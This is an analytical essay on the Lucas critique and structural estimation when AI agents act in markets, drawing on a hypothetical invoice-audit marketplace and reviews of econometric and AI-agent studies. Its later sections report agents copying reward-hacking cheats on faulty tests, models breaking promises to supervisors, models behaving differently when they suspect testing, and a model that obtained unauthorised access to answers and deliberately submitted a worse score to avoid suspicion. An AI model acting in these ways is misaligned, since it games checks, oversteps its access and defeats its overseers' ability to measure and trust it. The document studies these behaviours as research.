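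An economist who estimated a structural model of this system would probably assume that it seeks returns. That assumption would fit decades of data, because an agent that seeks returns and an agent that seeks long-term bonds behave alike while interest rates fall. Their behavior differs only in the new regime, which is what the economist wants to predict. Human traders can also develop such habits, but a trader who keeps losing money has a reason to reconsider. The trading system may not change until its operator replaces it.

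Brunnermeier accepts that AI agents have deep parameters somewhere in their weights and learned objectives. He argues that researchers can't use them, because nobody can translate them into an economist's categories, and because behaviour also shifts with instructions, retraining and expected oversight. The Lucas critique therefore "bites twice" for AI agents. Old statistical relationships become less stable because the agents adapt faster and more thoroughly than people, and researchers can no longer use structural estimation to solve the problem.

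The paper asserts the first point without measuring how fast agents adapt. The second is too strong as a general claim. The analyst recovered the sellers' parameters from two regimes without looking inside any agent. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* points out that economists have never had to study neurons to learn about people. Brunnermeier himself allows for studies that vary an agent's inputs and record its outputs, estimates that give a range instead of a single value, and stress tests across systems and versions.

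Agents may behave differently in such tests than in ordinary use. Brunnermeier cites experiments in which some models changed their behaviour when they saw signs of testing or monitoring. The experimenters designed the situations to provoke this, so the results don't show how common it is in ordinary use. But if a seller's agent recognised a trial without audits as a test and wrote honest invoices, the analyst would wrongly conclude that the marketplace doesn't need an auditor. For similar reasons, Brunnermeier doubts that simulating a market with real AI agents solves the problem. The results may change with the model version, the instructions or the regime, so he recommends these simulations for exploring scenarios.

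A more modest possibility is that each version of an agent has its own deep parameters. While a seller uses the same model with the same instructions, the agent's response to the audit rate may be stable enough to estimate, but the analyst must observe it under at least two rates. If sellers change models every six months and the marketplace changes its audit rate once a year, no version will operate under both rates for long, and most of the comparison will be between different agents. The marketplace could avoid this by openly setting different rates for different groups of sellers at the same time.

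### When agents understand the rules better than people understand the agents

Structural prediction also depends on Lucas's condition that the people affected and the researcher "share a common view" of the shocks they have to forecast. In the marketplace, this condition is met if the analyst and the sellers' agents both believe the auditor checks each invoice with a probability of 0.2.

Brunnermeier's main argument is that AI agents may break this condition in one direction. He says someone understands a phenomenon, for a given question, if a more detailed correct account of it would not change their answer. Doctors understood aspirin in this sense for decades before anyone discovered how it works in 1971, because the discovery didn't change how they prescribed it. Understanding is asymmetric if one side can anticipate the other's responses while the other keeps misreading the first.

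Brunnermeier's example is the 2016 match between DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Commentators took the program's 37th move in the second game for a mistake and only later saw how strong it was. Brunnermeier expects central banks to face a similar problem. Traders' AI agents can be trained on the banks' speeches, minutes and past decisions, but the banks can't read the agents' decision rules. An economist in that position may find the agents' stable features without recognising that they are stable.

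A variation on the audit example shows what would go wrong. Suppose half of all invoices are for goods and half for services, and the auditor checks 40% of the invoices for goods and none for services. The average rate is still 0.2, and nobody at the marketplace has noticed the pattern, but the sellers' agents have worked it out from their fines. They don't pad invoices for goods at all, and they pad invoices for services by 10%. Average padding is therefore 5%, but the analyst's formula predicts 2%. Ending the audits would raise padding by 5 points, not the 8 that the analyst expects.

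In this case the formula has the agents' objective right, but the analyst is wrong about the audit rate the agents forecast. Lucas's condition therefore matters even to someone who knows every deep parameter. The marketplace could restore the common view without reading any agent's weights if it chose invoices to audit at random and published the rate. Brunnermeier also favours simple, strict rules and genuine randomness, because he expects AI agents to find any hidden pattern in an authority's actions.

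However, he departs from Lucas's advice to be open with the public. He sees a case for central banks to reveal less, because traders could use AI to exploit a predictable central bank, for example by taking risks that force it to rescue them. The two positions don't always conflict. A marketplace that publishes its audit rate but picks invoices at random gives sellers all the information Lucas's advice calls for, without a pattern to exploit. A central bank has less room to do this, since it cannot sensibly choose at random which crises to respond to.

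In *Discussion of Brunnermeier's "Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance"*, from the same conference, Rajan questioned whether AI makes a qualitative difference. He asked whether the contest is between humans and AI or between two sides that each have both. The marketplace's analyst could use an AI system to search the audit records for patterns, and would probably find the one between goods and services quickly. Brunnermeier thinks that an authority with its own AI tools would still be at a disadvantage. That seems plausible for a central bank facing many secretive traders, but less so for a marketplace that can see every invoice.

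Rajan also asked whether humans are any less opaque or misaligned than AI. Banks have long dealt with people whose motives they couldn't verify. They ask for collateral, make decision-makers share the losses, and limit how much anyone can borrow. These safeguards don't require predicting the other side's behavior, so they are a good answer to Brunnermeier's worry about financial stability. They help less with attribution. Collateral protects a lender if a borrower's trading agent fails, but it doesn't help establish whether that agent or another one caused a market crash.

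The comparison with humans also leaves out economists' experience. Brunnermeier notes that centuries of observation have taught them how much detail they need to answer a given question about people, and that nobody has established this for AI agents. Researchers could learn it, but a new generation of models might make some of that knowledge outdated.

Rajan thinks that differences between AI systems should make it harder for them to act in concert. As an informal illustration, he asked three chatbots to rewrite "Mary had a little lamb" more elegantly and got three different verses. Such variety may protect markets, but it complicates structural estimation. Suppose half of the sellers' agents act as if a point of padding brought in $10 and half as if it brought in $14. If the analyst models them as one average agent with a gain of $12, the formula predicts no padding at an audit rate of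 0.3, but the sellers whose agents act on the $14 gain would still pad their invoices by 2%.

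## The reply that the shift is often small

Structural estimation takes a lot of work, and it is unnecessary if the old relationship survives the policy change. Goutsmedt and colleagues describe how some of the economists Lucas had criticised, including Lawrence Klein and Alan Blinder, questioned whether changes in people's decision rules could explain the high inflation and unemployment of the 1970s, and looked for the main causes elsewhere.

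Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, recorded the evidence given in every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's paper. They found virtually no evidence that the critique had mattered in real data, and numerous studies that seemed to refute it for particular relationships. Their own example, money demand in the UK, relied on a test for super exogeneity.

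### Super exogeneity and how to test for it

An input, such as the audit rate in the marketplace, is super exogenous if it meets two conditions. A researcher can estimate its relationship to an outcome, such as padding, without modelling how the input is determined, and that relationship stays the same when the process determining the input changes. Lucas's argument implies that inputs set by policy usually fail the second condition. No relationship can hold under every conceivable change, so a claim of super exogeneity always refers to some class of changes.

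In the marketplace, both the version where sellers see the day's audit rate and the version where they know only the average fit one equation:

padding = 10 + γ × (day's rate) + (−40 − γ) × (average rate)

where γ is the sellers' response to the day's rate. If they can see that rate, γ is −40 and the last term vanishes, so the relationship holds whatever happens to the average. If they know only the average, γ is 0. A fall in the average from 0.2 to 0.1 then raises padding from 2% to 6% on every day, and a regression on daily rates cannot explain the jump.

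Hendry and Santos (2010), in *An Automatic Test of Super Exogeneity*, look for such jumps in three steps:

1. Model the input on its own, and find the periods when it departed from its usual behaviour by more than chance would explain.
2. Add a separate term for each of those periods to the equation that links the input to the outcome.
3. Check whether the added terms jointly improve the fit. If they do, the relationship moved when the input's process moved, and the input is not super exogenous.

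They applied the test to how much money people in the UK held for spending between 1964 and 1989. The inputs were total spending, inflation and the interest people gave up by holding money. The first step flagged ten shifts, one of them in the quarter of 1973 when the UK introduced value-added tax. Adding terms for these shifts did not significantly improve the equation for money holdings. With a looser threshold, the first step flagged 37 shifts, and the test then narrowly rejected super exogeneity at the 5% level, though so many extra terms left few observations to estimate from. Hendry and Santos concluded that there was minimal evidence that super exogeneity failed. In 1992, Favero and Hendry had reached a similar conclusion about US money demand.

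The 1992 paper also concluded that a test can detect the problem Lucas described only if the input's average shifts. Hendry and Santos illustrate this with a simulated system of two variables. When they changed every coefficient drastically but kept the long-run averages the same, a standard stability test detected the change less than 15% of the time. When they made a much smaller change that moved the averages, the test detected it almost every time.

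In the marketplace, suppose sellers know only the average audit rate, and the auditor then starts alternating between rates of 0.15 and 0.25. Once the sellers' agents spot the pattern, they pad by 4% on low-rate days and not at all on high-rate days. Their response to the day's rate has gone from 0 to −40, but average padding is still 2% and the average audit rate is still 0.2. In noisy data, the test could easily miss this change.

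### How much the estimates move

Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, simulated an economy in which policy changes substantially affected the estimated relationships, but the super exogeneity test could not detect these effects in small samples. In Hendry and Santos's simulations, their test detected one failure of super exogeneity 61% of the time when the input's average rose by two standard deviations for the last 50 of 300 observations, but only 10% of the time when the rise covered the last 20 of 100. A hundred quarterly observations take 25 years to collect, so many of the studies that seemed to refute Lucas may have had little chance of finding evidence for his critique.

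Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, measured both how far the estimates moved and whether a test detected the change. He simulated economies in which households and firms look ahead and know the central bank's rule. After 120 quarters, the rule changed by about as much as researchers think the US Federal Reserve's rule changed around 1980. According to one set of estimates he used, the Fed raised interest rates by 0.81 percentage points for each extra point of inflation before 1980, and by 1.53 points after 1987.

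Rudebusch then fitted equations that ignored expectations, the kind Lucas had warned against, to each half of the data. In the median case with forward-looking behaviour, the test rejected stability 6% of the time, when chance would produce 5%. The highest rejection rate was 16%. The estimates also changed little. The sum of the coefficients on past inflation, which economists had used to judge whether there is a permanent trade-off between inflation and unemployment, varied by at most 0.18 across the policy rules.

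Rudebusch argued that the estimates depend only weakly on policy, so even a large change in the Fed's rule shifts them only slightly. This dependence is stronger when spending is more sensitive to interest rates. In a simpler version of the model with extremely forward-looking people, doubling that sensitivity raised the variation in one coefficient from 0.28 to 0.42. He also objected that Lindé's simulated economy was a type that reproduces actual business cycles poorly.

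People in these simulations recognise the new rule immediately. The result therefore doesn't depend on slow adaptation, which Lucas had already rejected as a defence of the old methods, and it could hold for AI agents that respond at once. If the marketplace's fine were $2 per point of padding instead of $40, sellers' agents would pad by 9.6% at an audit rate of 0.2 and by 10% without audits. An analyst who assumed that padding would stay the same would be wrong by only 0.4 points, even if every agent read the announcement and adapted perfectly within a second.

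Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, nevertheless found that the critique had mattered for US monetary policy. In their main simulation, the Fed at first responds so weakly to inflation that the economy has many possible equilibria. Its later, stronger response leaves only one. Rudebusch had raised the early response to avoid having many equilibria, because his method required stable economies. The stronger response also makes the simulated economy less volatile, so the errors in the estimated equations shrink. The usual tests assume that errors are equally large before and after the policy change, so they are likely to miss a real change in the coefficients. Once Lubik and Surico corrected for the change in error size, they found instability in both simulated and actual US data.

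The US evidence is therefore mixed, and the early tests' failure to find a shift is, by itself, only weak evidence that there wasn't one. But Lubik and Surico's correction doesn't make the shifts larger, so Rudebusch's point about their size still holds for changes that don't alter the type of equilibrium. Models with forward-looking agents aren't necessarily more reliable when policy changes. Estrella and Fuhrer (1999) found that some of them were less stable across changes in monetary policy than backward-looking models that fitted the data better.

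A marketplace may process more invoices in a day than there are quarters in US history, so it could test the relationships in its data better than a macroeconomist can with quarterly data. However, it can do this only if it has previously changed how it sets its audit rate.

### Why forecasts fail

In *Forecast Failure, Expectations Formation, and the Lucas Critique*, Hendry (2000) splits the error in an economic forecast into eight components and shows that systematic failure comes mainly from unexpected shifts in the long-run average of what the model forecasts. Changes in how strongly people react to events matter less for forecasts, because the resulting errors are sometimes positive and sometimes negative and tend to cancel out. Many economists had instead taken bad forecast failures as support for Lucas.

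Suppose new sellers whose customers rarely read their invoices join the marketplace, and average padding rises from 2% to 5%. A model that predicts a return to 2% will forecast too low month after month, even though none of the original sellers has changed its decision rule. A crude forecast that next month's padding will equal this month's is wrong by 3 percentage points once and then right again. Hendry notes that simple methods of this kind tend to win forecasting competitions.

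He then argues that sensible people will use such methods too. If they do, a change in policy changes their forecasts but not the rule that produces them. Suppose sellers learn each day's audit rate the next morning, and their agents use it as the forecast for the new day. Padding is then 10 − 40 × yesterday's rate. When audits end, padding rises to 10% after one day, as an analyst who had estimated the rule from old data would have predicted.

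The rule works when the audit rate jumps, but not when it follows a repeating pattern. If the auditor alternates daily between rates of 0.25 and zero, the agents pad invoices by 10% on days with audits and not at all on days without. They lose an average of $25 per invoice, while an agent that spotted the pattern would gain $25. An operator would soon notice the $50 difference and replace the rule.

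Marcellino and Salmon (2001), in *Robust Decision Theory and the Lucas Critique*, make a more general version of Hendry's argument. Engineers design control systems to perform acceptably even when their model of the world is wrong, and people who choose their decision rules the same way may not need to revise them when policy changes. Such a rule usually performs worse than the best rule for the current regime. That sacrifice makes sense for someone who can't easily change course, but less so for an operator who can rewrite an agent's instructions in minutes.

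Marcellino and Salmon also think Lucas was inconsistent. If people's decision rules were optimal, they would already include a response to every policy the government might adopt, and would never have to change. An agent built on a language model may come close to having such a rule, since it can respond to a new announcement without any change to its weights or instructions. But this doesn't help an analyst whose data contain no such announcement.

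Hendry himself warns that changes too subtle to disrupt a forecast can still lead to bad policy. In one of his simulations, almost every coefficient changed sign halfway through, but stability tests detected the change less than a quarter of the time. Estimates from the whole sample then sometimes gave the wrong sign for the effect of a policy change. He expects researchers to discover such mistakes quickly after a policy change, since most policies shift averages, but admits this is "cold comfort" to anyone subjected to the wrong policy.

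### Interventions too small to look like a new regime

*Modest policy interventions* (Leeper and Zha, 2003) gives a way to judge in advance whether the old estimates are safe to use. In its model, monetary policy switches at random between a regime of low money growth and one of high money growth. People know this can happen but can't observe the current regime, so they infer it from what the central bank does. An intervention has a direct effect, which is what would happen if people's beliefs about the regime stayed the same. It may also have an expectations-formation effect, which arises if people start to think the regime has changed. Lucas's critique concerns the second effect, and the old estimates include only the first.

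To judge the risk, Leeper and Zha divide an intervention's direct effect by the usual standard deviation of such effects. If the result stays well below 2, the intervention is "modest", because people have seen similar interventions under the current regime and have no particular reason to revise their beliefs.

How long a shift lasts matters as well as its size. If the marketplace's daily audit rate is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.15 and 0.25, its standard deviation is about 0.029. A single day at 0.15 is 1.7 standard deviations below the average, which is unusual but not alarming. Ten days in a row at 0.18 are more suspicious, because ordinary daily variations would mostly cancel out. The ten-day total is 0.2 below its average, or 2.2 standard deviations of that total. Leeper and Zha found that a small but lasting intervention is more likely to invalidate the old estimates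 than a large but brief one.

Many interventions that the Federal Reserve routinely considers turned out to be modest, yet still large enough to matter to policymakers. Even when the score is high, the old estimates may still hold, because the two regimes may be so similar that it makes little difference which one people believe is in place.

The method assumes that people judge the regime by the authority's actions. Leeper and Zha defend this assumption by arguing that a sceptical public trusts actions more than statements, but it is doubtful for an AI agent that reads an announcement and believes it. If the marketplace announces a permanent cut in its average audit rate from 0.2 to 0.19, the cut is a third of a standard deviation on any given day, but sellers' agents immediately raise their padding by 0.4 points. Harrison (2014) argues that researchers should also apply the modesty test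 to announced interest-rate paths, and trust the estimates only if the announcement is unlikely to change what people believe about how policy works.

Agents may also know more than the analyst about why policy varies. Suppose spare computing capacity determines the daily audit rate, and sellers' agents can observe that capacity and use it to predict the rate with a standard deviation of 0.005. If they expect a rate of 0.2 and it is 0.18 one day, the difference is four standard deviations for them but less than one for the analyst. An authority that wants to stay within modest limits therefore has to measure variation as the agents see it.

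### Combining past surprises to reproduce a new rule

Most policy changes that people want to evaluate are ones everyone will notice. An older method, from Sims and Zha, predicts the effects of such changes by assuming a new surprise in every period, each just large enough to make the new rule hold. But the method assumes that people keep expecting the old rule, however long the surprises continue.

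In *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, McKay and Wolf (2023) instead use several surprises at a single date. Some change policy immediately, and others are news about policy in later periods. A researcher can combine them to reproduce both the path of policy under the new rule and people's expectations of that path.

Suppose sellers can hold an invoice back for a week, so their padding depends on next week's audit rate as well as this week's. The marketplace has made two announcements in the past:

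| Announcement | Change in padding this week | Change in padding next week |
|---|---|---|
| Audit rate 0.04 lower this week only | +1.6 points | None |
| Audit rate 0.04 lower next week only | −0.4 points | +2.0 points |

An analyst wants to predict the effect of announcing a cut of 0.02 this week and 0.04 next week. Adding half of the first row to all of the second gives a rise of 0.4 points this week and 2 points next week. This calculation allows for the sellers' adaptation without a formula for what they gain. If the new policy is a rule that ties the audit rate to padding, the analyst looks for the combination that satisfies the rule in both weeks.

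The method requires specific assumptions about how private behaviour depends on policy:

- The economy is linear, so doubling a policy change doubles its effect, a cut has the opposite effect to a rise, and neither depends on the state of the economy.
- Policy affects people's behaviour only through the current value and expected future path of the instrument, such as an interest rate. They respond in the same way whether a rule or a one-off decision produces that path. (Policy may also determine which of several equilibria occurs.)
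- People fully understand the new rule as soon as it takes effect.

An exact answer also requires as many different surprises as there are periods in the path. With fewer, the researcher chooses the combination that comes closest. McKay and Wolf used two well-known series of US monetary surprises, one with short-lived effects on interest rates and the other with gradual ones. They asked how the economy would have responded to a fall in investment under several alternative monetary rules. The two series were enough to reproduce most of the rules quite accurately, but not one that keeps the interest rate fixed.

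AI agents may satisfy the third assumption better than people do, because they can read a new rule in full and act on it immediately. The linearity assumption is less secure. At an audit rate of 0.2, padding is only 2%, yet a linear estimate predicts that raising the rate to 0.3 will reduce padding by 4 points, which would put it below zero. McKay and Wolf accept that their method suits changes in how a central bank smooths the business cycle better than changes in its inflation target, which move the economy's long-run position.

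The assumption about the expected path matters most, and it can fail when one operator controls many agents. Suppose the auditor estimates average padding from a quick sample each day and sets that day's audit rate at a tenth of the average in percentage points, so that 2% padding brings a rate of 0.2. A thousand independent sellers, each too small to affect the average, expect a rate of 0.2 and pad by 2%. If a single operator runs all the agents and maximises their combined gain, it takes into account that more padding brings more audits, so it pads by 1.1% and the audit rate settles at 0.11. But if the marketplace announced a fixed rate of 0.11, the same operator would pad by 5.6%. The expected path of audits is identical in the last two cases, so the difference in padding comes entirely from the rule.

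McKay and Wolf name another exception, when the authority knows something the public doesn't. If the marketplace raises its audit rate after discovering a new method of overcharging, the rise may alert sellers' agents that the method exists. Past surprise changes in the audit rate, made for other reasons, would not show how the agents respond to that information.

Current research treats surprises and announcements as different policies. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, from October 2026, examines what interest-rate path the Federal Reserve should have chosen at the start of 2006, using only data available by then. If the Fed acts through surprises, the recommended rates are much higher than the actual ones. This would take large surprises quarter after quarter, which makes it harder to believe that the public would keep being surprised. If the Fed announces its path in advance,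 the recommendation is a moderate rise followed by cuts.

The paper also shows that Lucas's critique isn't the only reason to distrust such advice. Researchers usually treat their estimates as exact when they calculate the best policy. In the paper's simulations, this led to larger losses, compared with the best possible policy, than a method that allows for uncertainty in the estimates. The median loss was almost eight times as large for surprises and three times as large for announcements.

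### When people can profit from the relationship itself

Evidence from financial markets gives less support to the view that shifts are small. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, studied 97 company characteristics that academic papers had found to predict stock returns. If a portfolio based on one of these predictors earned 1% a month in the original study's data, it earned on average about 0.74% a month between the end of those data and publication, and 0.42% after publication.

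The first fall, of 0.26 points, is an upper limit on how much of the original result was a statistical fluke. McLean and Pontiff attribute the further fall of 0.32 points to investors who learned of the predictor from the research and traded on it. Their purchases raise the prices of stocks predicted to do well, which lowers the return later buyers can earn. This is close to the process Soros described.

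These results don't contradict Rudebusch's, because the incentives differ. A household that fails to revise its spending plans after a change in the Fed's rule may lose very little. An investor who hears of a reliable predictor can make money by trading on it, and that trading weakens the predictor. Even so, a good part of the relationship survived. Returns after publication were higher among stocks that were risky or hard to trade, where acting on the research costs more.

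Findings about AI agents can create the same kind of opportunity. If a study reports that suppliers' agents usually give in after the third counter-offer, a buyer's agent that can read the study can try holding out longer on its next order. It would face few of the costs that seem to have discouraged traders from exploiting some of the stock-market predictors.

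## How fast and how far AI agents adapt

Lucas's followers and the economists who think shifts are usually small disagree partly about how long an estimate stays usable after the rules change, which researchers can measure. It depends on how far agents' behaviour eventually moves and how quickly it gets there.

Suppose the marketplace announces a rule change, and each day the sellers' agents close a fixed share of the gap between their current padding and the level that suits the new rule. An analyst keeps using the old figure and can tolerate an error of 1 percentage point.

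| Eventual change in padding | Share of remaining gap closed each day | Days until the error exceeds 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 10% | 1.3 |
| 8 points | 1% | 13 |
| 2 points | 10% | 6.6 |
| 2 points | 1% | 69 |
| 0.4 points | Any | Never |

How fast agents adapt matters a great deal in every row except the last, where it makes no difference. That row corresponds to Rudebusch's defence of the old estimates. Experiments and simulations now offer some evidence on both the speed and the extent of adaptation, though few involve an announced rule change.

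### From hundreds of periods to one sentence

Early simulations suggested that AI agents would adapt slowly. In *Can an AI agent hit a moving target?* (Rui Shi, revised October 2022), simulated households learned by trial and error how much to spend and how much money to hold. Once they were used to a 2% inflation target, the authority raised it to 10% without telling them. Their consumption fell by about 40%, yet they kept their old habits for about 600 periods. The household that experimented most adjusted first. In a second comparison, a household that had never seen such a shift took about 1,000 periods to catch up with two that had.

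These households adapted through retraining, in small steps after each period. To convert a learning speed from periods to calendar time, we need to know how often the agent acts. If a period were a month, 600 periods would take 50 years, but a seller's agent that sends 600 invoices a day would gain as much experience in a day.

An agent built on a language model can also adapt by reading. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Sumer Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code to get around the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish. The models' weights never changed, so any adaptation came through context or saved notes.

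Some agents worked in teams and could open a record of their teammates' code. Of the agents that saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record held only honest work. That gap probably overstates the effect of the example, because teams with a tempting problem were more likely to have a cheat in their record. When Vaid planted the records instead, including one accepted cheat rather than none raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96%.

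An accepted cheat gives an agent two kinds of information: that the system lets cheats through, and how to write one. Responding to the first is adaptation to a rule, while responding to the second is closer to imitation. Other experiments with the same model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, help to separate them:

| What the agents saw | How many cheated |
|---|---|
| An empty record | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| An empty record, and a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests counts as accepted | 30 of 68 (44%) |
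| A teammate's cheat, without that sentence or any label | 54 of 84 (64%) |
| A teammate's cheat marked as accepted, with the sentence | 81 of 84 (96%) |

The sentence alone adds 38 points and the example alone adds 58, but together they add only 90. If the example is already there, the sentence and label add 32, so there is no single correct way to divide the cheating between rule and imitation. These differences are also approximate, because the rows come from three experiments that may have used slightly different sets of problems.

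When an authority reverses a rule, agents that respond only to the rule should go back to their old behaviour, but agents that have learned a method may keep using it. Telling agents that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a cheat and penalised it cut copying only from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw those cheats, 59 cheated anyway. An analyst who knows only the current rule could therefore predict agents' behaviour badly, because it also depends on what they saw under earlier rules.

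Models also differ in ways unrelated to adaptation. Seeing one accepted cheat raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86% and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. If a firm switched from GPT-4.1 to Claude and cheating stopped, it would be because the operator replaced the model, not because any agent learned. The ranking may not hold elsewhere, since Vaid notes that another team found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

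Agents quickly formed a habit of cheating, but it didn't always last. When agents moved on to a second problem in the same conversation, with an empty record, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, against 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so little of the change carried over through stored memory, at least in this form.

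The largest experiment placed agents in 12 networks of 256, where each could see the latest code of six neighbours without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. Where honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2% of the rest. This gap does not measure imitation alone, because some agents cheated before any neighbour had, and in a separate experiment, watching six honest teammates fail raised cheating from zero to 14%. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

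These results show that behaviour can change by tens of percentage points from one submission to the next. But they all concern programming problems with a faulty test, and in most experiments the first cheat was planted. How often deployed agents face similar situations is unknown.

### Retraining can change the response itself

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies retraining, a slower way for agents to adapt. Developers train models partly by having an automated grader score the models' answers. A model that tries to get high scores from the grader and one that tries to do what its developers want behave alike as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

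To tell them apart, the researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved early and late in one training run, which included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who want honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and breaking the promise was the way to complete the task.

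| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Training made the model's behaviour depend much more on its beliefs about the regime. This complicates structural estimation, because observing an agent under two regimes is enough to estimate its response only while the agent stays the same. An analyst who had carefully measured the early version under both beliefs would have predicted a difference of 16 points for its successor, about a fifth of the true figure.

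The pattern was similar on harmless choices, such as whether to write code with single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the grader's influence grew during training, while the balance between other authorities, such as users and company leaders, changed much less. But the evidence for this growth was mixed on two of the four evaluations the researchers used most.

Højmark and colleagues stress that their evidence for the trend comes from one training run of one family of models, mostly on short tasks. Their experiment compares stages of training. It shows how far a retrained model might move if it came to believe the grader's rule had changed, but not how fast, because they didn't change the rule halfway through to see how long the model took to respond.

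### Behaviour under test

If a model's behaviour depends on its prediction of what a grader rewards, a relationship measured in a test comes from one regime, in which the model expects to be graded. The relationship may not hold when the model expects no grading.

Højmark and colleagues give examples of models that recognised such a test. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between user and grader as a test, and wrote its code the way the user preferred. The researchers picked these transcripts by hand, so we can't tell from them how often this happens. The team planted beliefs through training instead of stating them in the instructions, partly because models might recognise the test.

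Anthropic reports that a version of Claude Mythos that had gained unauthorised access to a task's answers deliberately submitted a worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Anthropic also found that in about 5% of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity showed signs that it was taking a grader into account, even when neither the prompt nor the model's own reasoning mentioned one. What a model writes is therefore not a reliable guide to whether it thinks it is being graded.

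Test-dependent behaviour can bias an estimate in a way that more data won't fix. Suppose the marketplace runs a trial without audits, and 30% of the sellers' agents take it for a test and write honest invoices. The rest pad by 10%, so average padding in the trial is 7%. With audits it was 2%, so the analyst concludes that the auditor prevents 5 points of padding. It prevents 8, because all the agents would pad by 10% if none suspected a test.

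Goldstein (2026), however, argues in *AI Trading in Financial Markets* that experiments on AI agents are quite credible. His reason is that human subjects may behave differently in a laboratory, but AI agents don't distinguish it from the field. This is plausible for the simple learning algorithms he studies, whose only inputs are market conditions and their own profits, but much less so for language models, whose inputs may include clues about which setting they are in.

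### Simulated markets

Goldstein also points out that no available data show which traders use which algorithms. Evidence on how AI traders adapt to each other therefore comes mostly from simulation. In two working papers with Winston Dou and Yan Ji, he simulated markets in which each speculator keeps a table of the profit it expects from each action in each situation. The speculators update their tables after every trade, which is a simple form of retraining.

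The basic version of these speculators learned, without communicating, to trade less aggressively than they would under competition, which kept their joint profits high. This happened when random trading by other market participants was low and when it was high, but not in between. When it was low, the speculators learned that trading aggressively would provoke their rivals to retaliate. When it was high, a few bad experiences led them to avoid aggressive strategies that would have been profitable. An analyst with data only from the two extremes would wrongly expect the same behaviour in between.

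A more advanced version can plan by anticipating how a trade now will affect later opportunities. The simulated market also contains trend-followers, who buy when prices have risen. After good news, the planning speculators pushed the price above the asset's true value and then sold, profiting at the trend-followers' expense. A trend-following rule that had worked well on past prices could therefore start losing money once such speculators arrived. Goldstein's results describe where the agents end up after learning, so they are better evidence of how far agents adapt than of how fast.

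Shimao (2026), in *The opposing informational effects of AI trading*, breaks adaptation into stages. Some investors in a simulated market adopt a stronger forecasting algorithm, which gets more out of public data and so relies less on its owner's private information. Prices then reveal less private information, and their precision on Shimao's measure falls from 2.47 to 2.26 when the algorithm first trades, and to 2.07 after investors retrain.

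An analyst who measured the effect at first deployment would find a loss of 0.21, but the eventual loss is 0.40. In one example, much of the additional loss came from investors who never upgraded but retrained on prices that other people's algorithms had changed. Their adaptation is still part of the upgrade's effect. Even before anyone retrains, the changed prices enter the records that every algorithm reads, and so change its orders.

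Shimao also ran a version with neural networks and retrained them six times. When each round used fresh data, some of the networks' coefficients kept drifting. The first column of the table at the start of this section assumes that behaviour settles at a new level, which may not happen in some markets.

In *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (October 2026) trained three types of agent on real hourly prices of three cryptocurrencies. One type sought steady returns, another earned a bonus for frequent trading, and a third for following recent trends. The trend-follower suffered the most frequent spells of heavy losses, but also the shortest. Each type trained alone, and the agents' trades did not affect prices, so the differences between the types reflect the rewards the researchers chose and are not evidence of adaptation. The findings also rest on one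 training run per configuration and on visual inspection of graphs.

Aldridge (2026), in *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets*, works out mathematically what changes when trades do move prices. In the simplest case,

return = β × (direction of the last move) + news

where β is positive if trend-followers dominate and negative if most traders bet against the last move. If β is as large as the standard deviation of the news, a run of falling prices lasts 6.3 periods on average with trend-followers in charge and 1.2 periods with their opponents. A trend-follower's own losing spells last at most two periods, because it sells after each fall, but its selling prolongs the market's fall. Studying the agent alone would make it look like a source of brief stress only.

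When profit-seeking traders in this model can choose whether to join the trend-followers, learning leads either all of them or none of them to join, depending on how many had joined at the start. The same small rule change could therefore have almost no effect in one market and transform another.

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026), the other October model, simulates AI agents that manage savings for many clients. It uses real returns of 20 large US companies from 1990 to 2022, but the agents follow fixed rules and are not language models. Many of them sell when prices become volatile or when a client's losses pass a threshold. The worst five-day falls they cause are 1.47 to 1.90 times as large as those caused by an automated adviser that has the same views but reviews each client every 21 trading days.

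None of Kohli's agents adapts. Their decision rules stay the same and lead them all to sell at once, so a sudden collective change in behaviour is not by itself a sign of adaptation. An analyst who had seen these rules operate in earlier volatile periods could have predicted the selling.

In Kohli's simulation, spreading trades over several days, varying the agents' thresholds and capping their trading under stress together reduced the worst falls by 63%. Using more AI providers made almost no difference. The 63% is the effect once the measures are in place. Agents or operators that knew a cap was coming would have reason to sell before it took effect, and the simulation doesn't allow for this. Kohli acknowledges that other traders might anticipate the agents' sales, and that there is not yet large-scale data on real trading of this kind.

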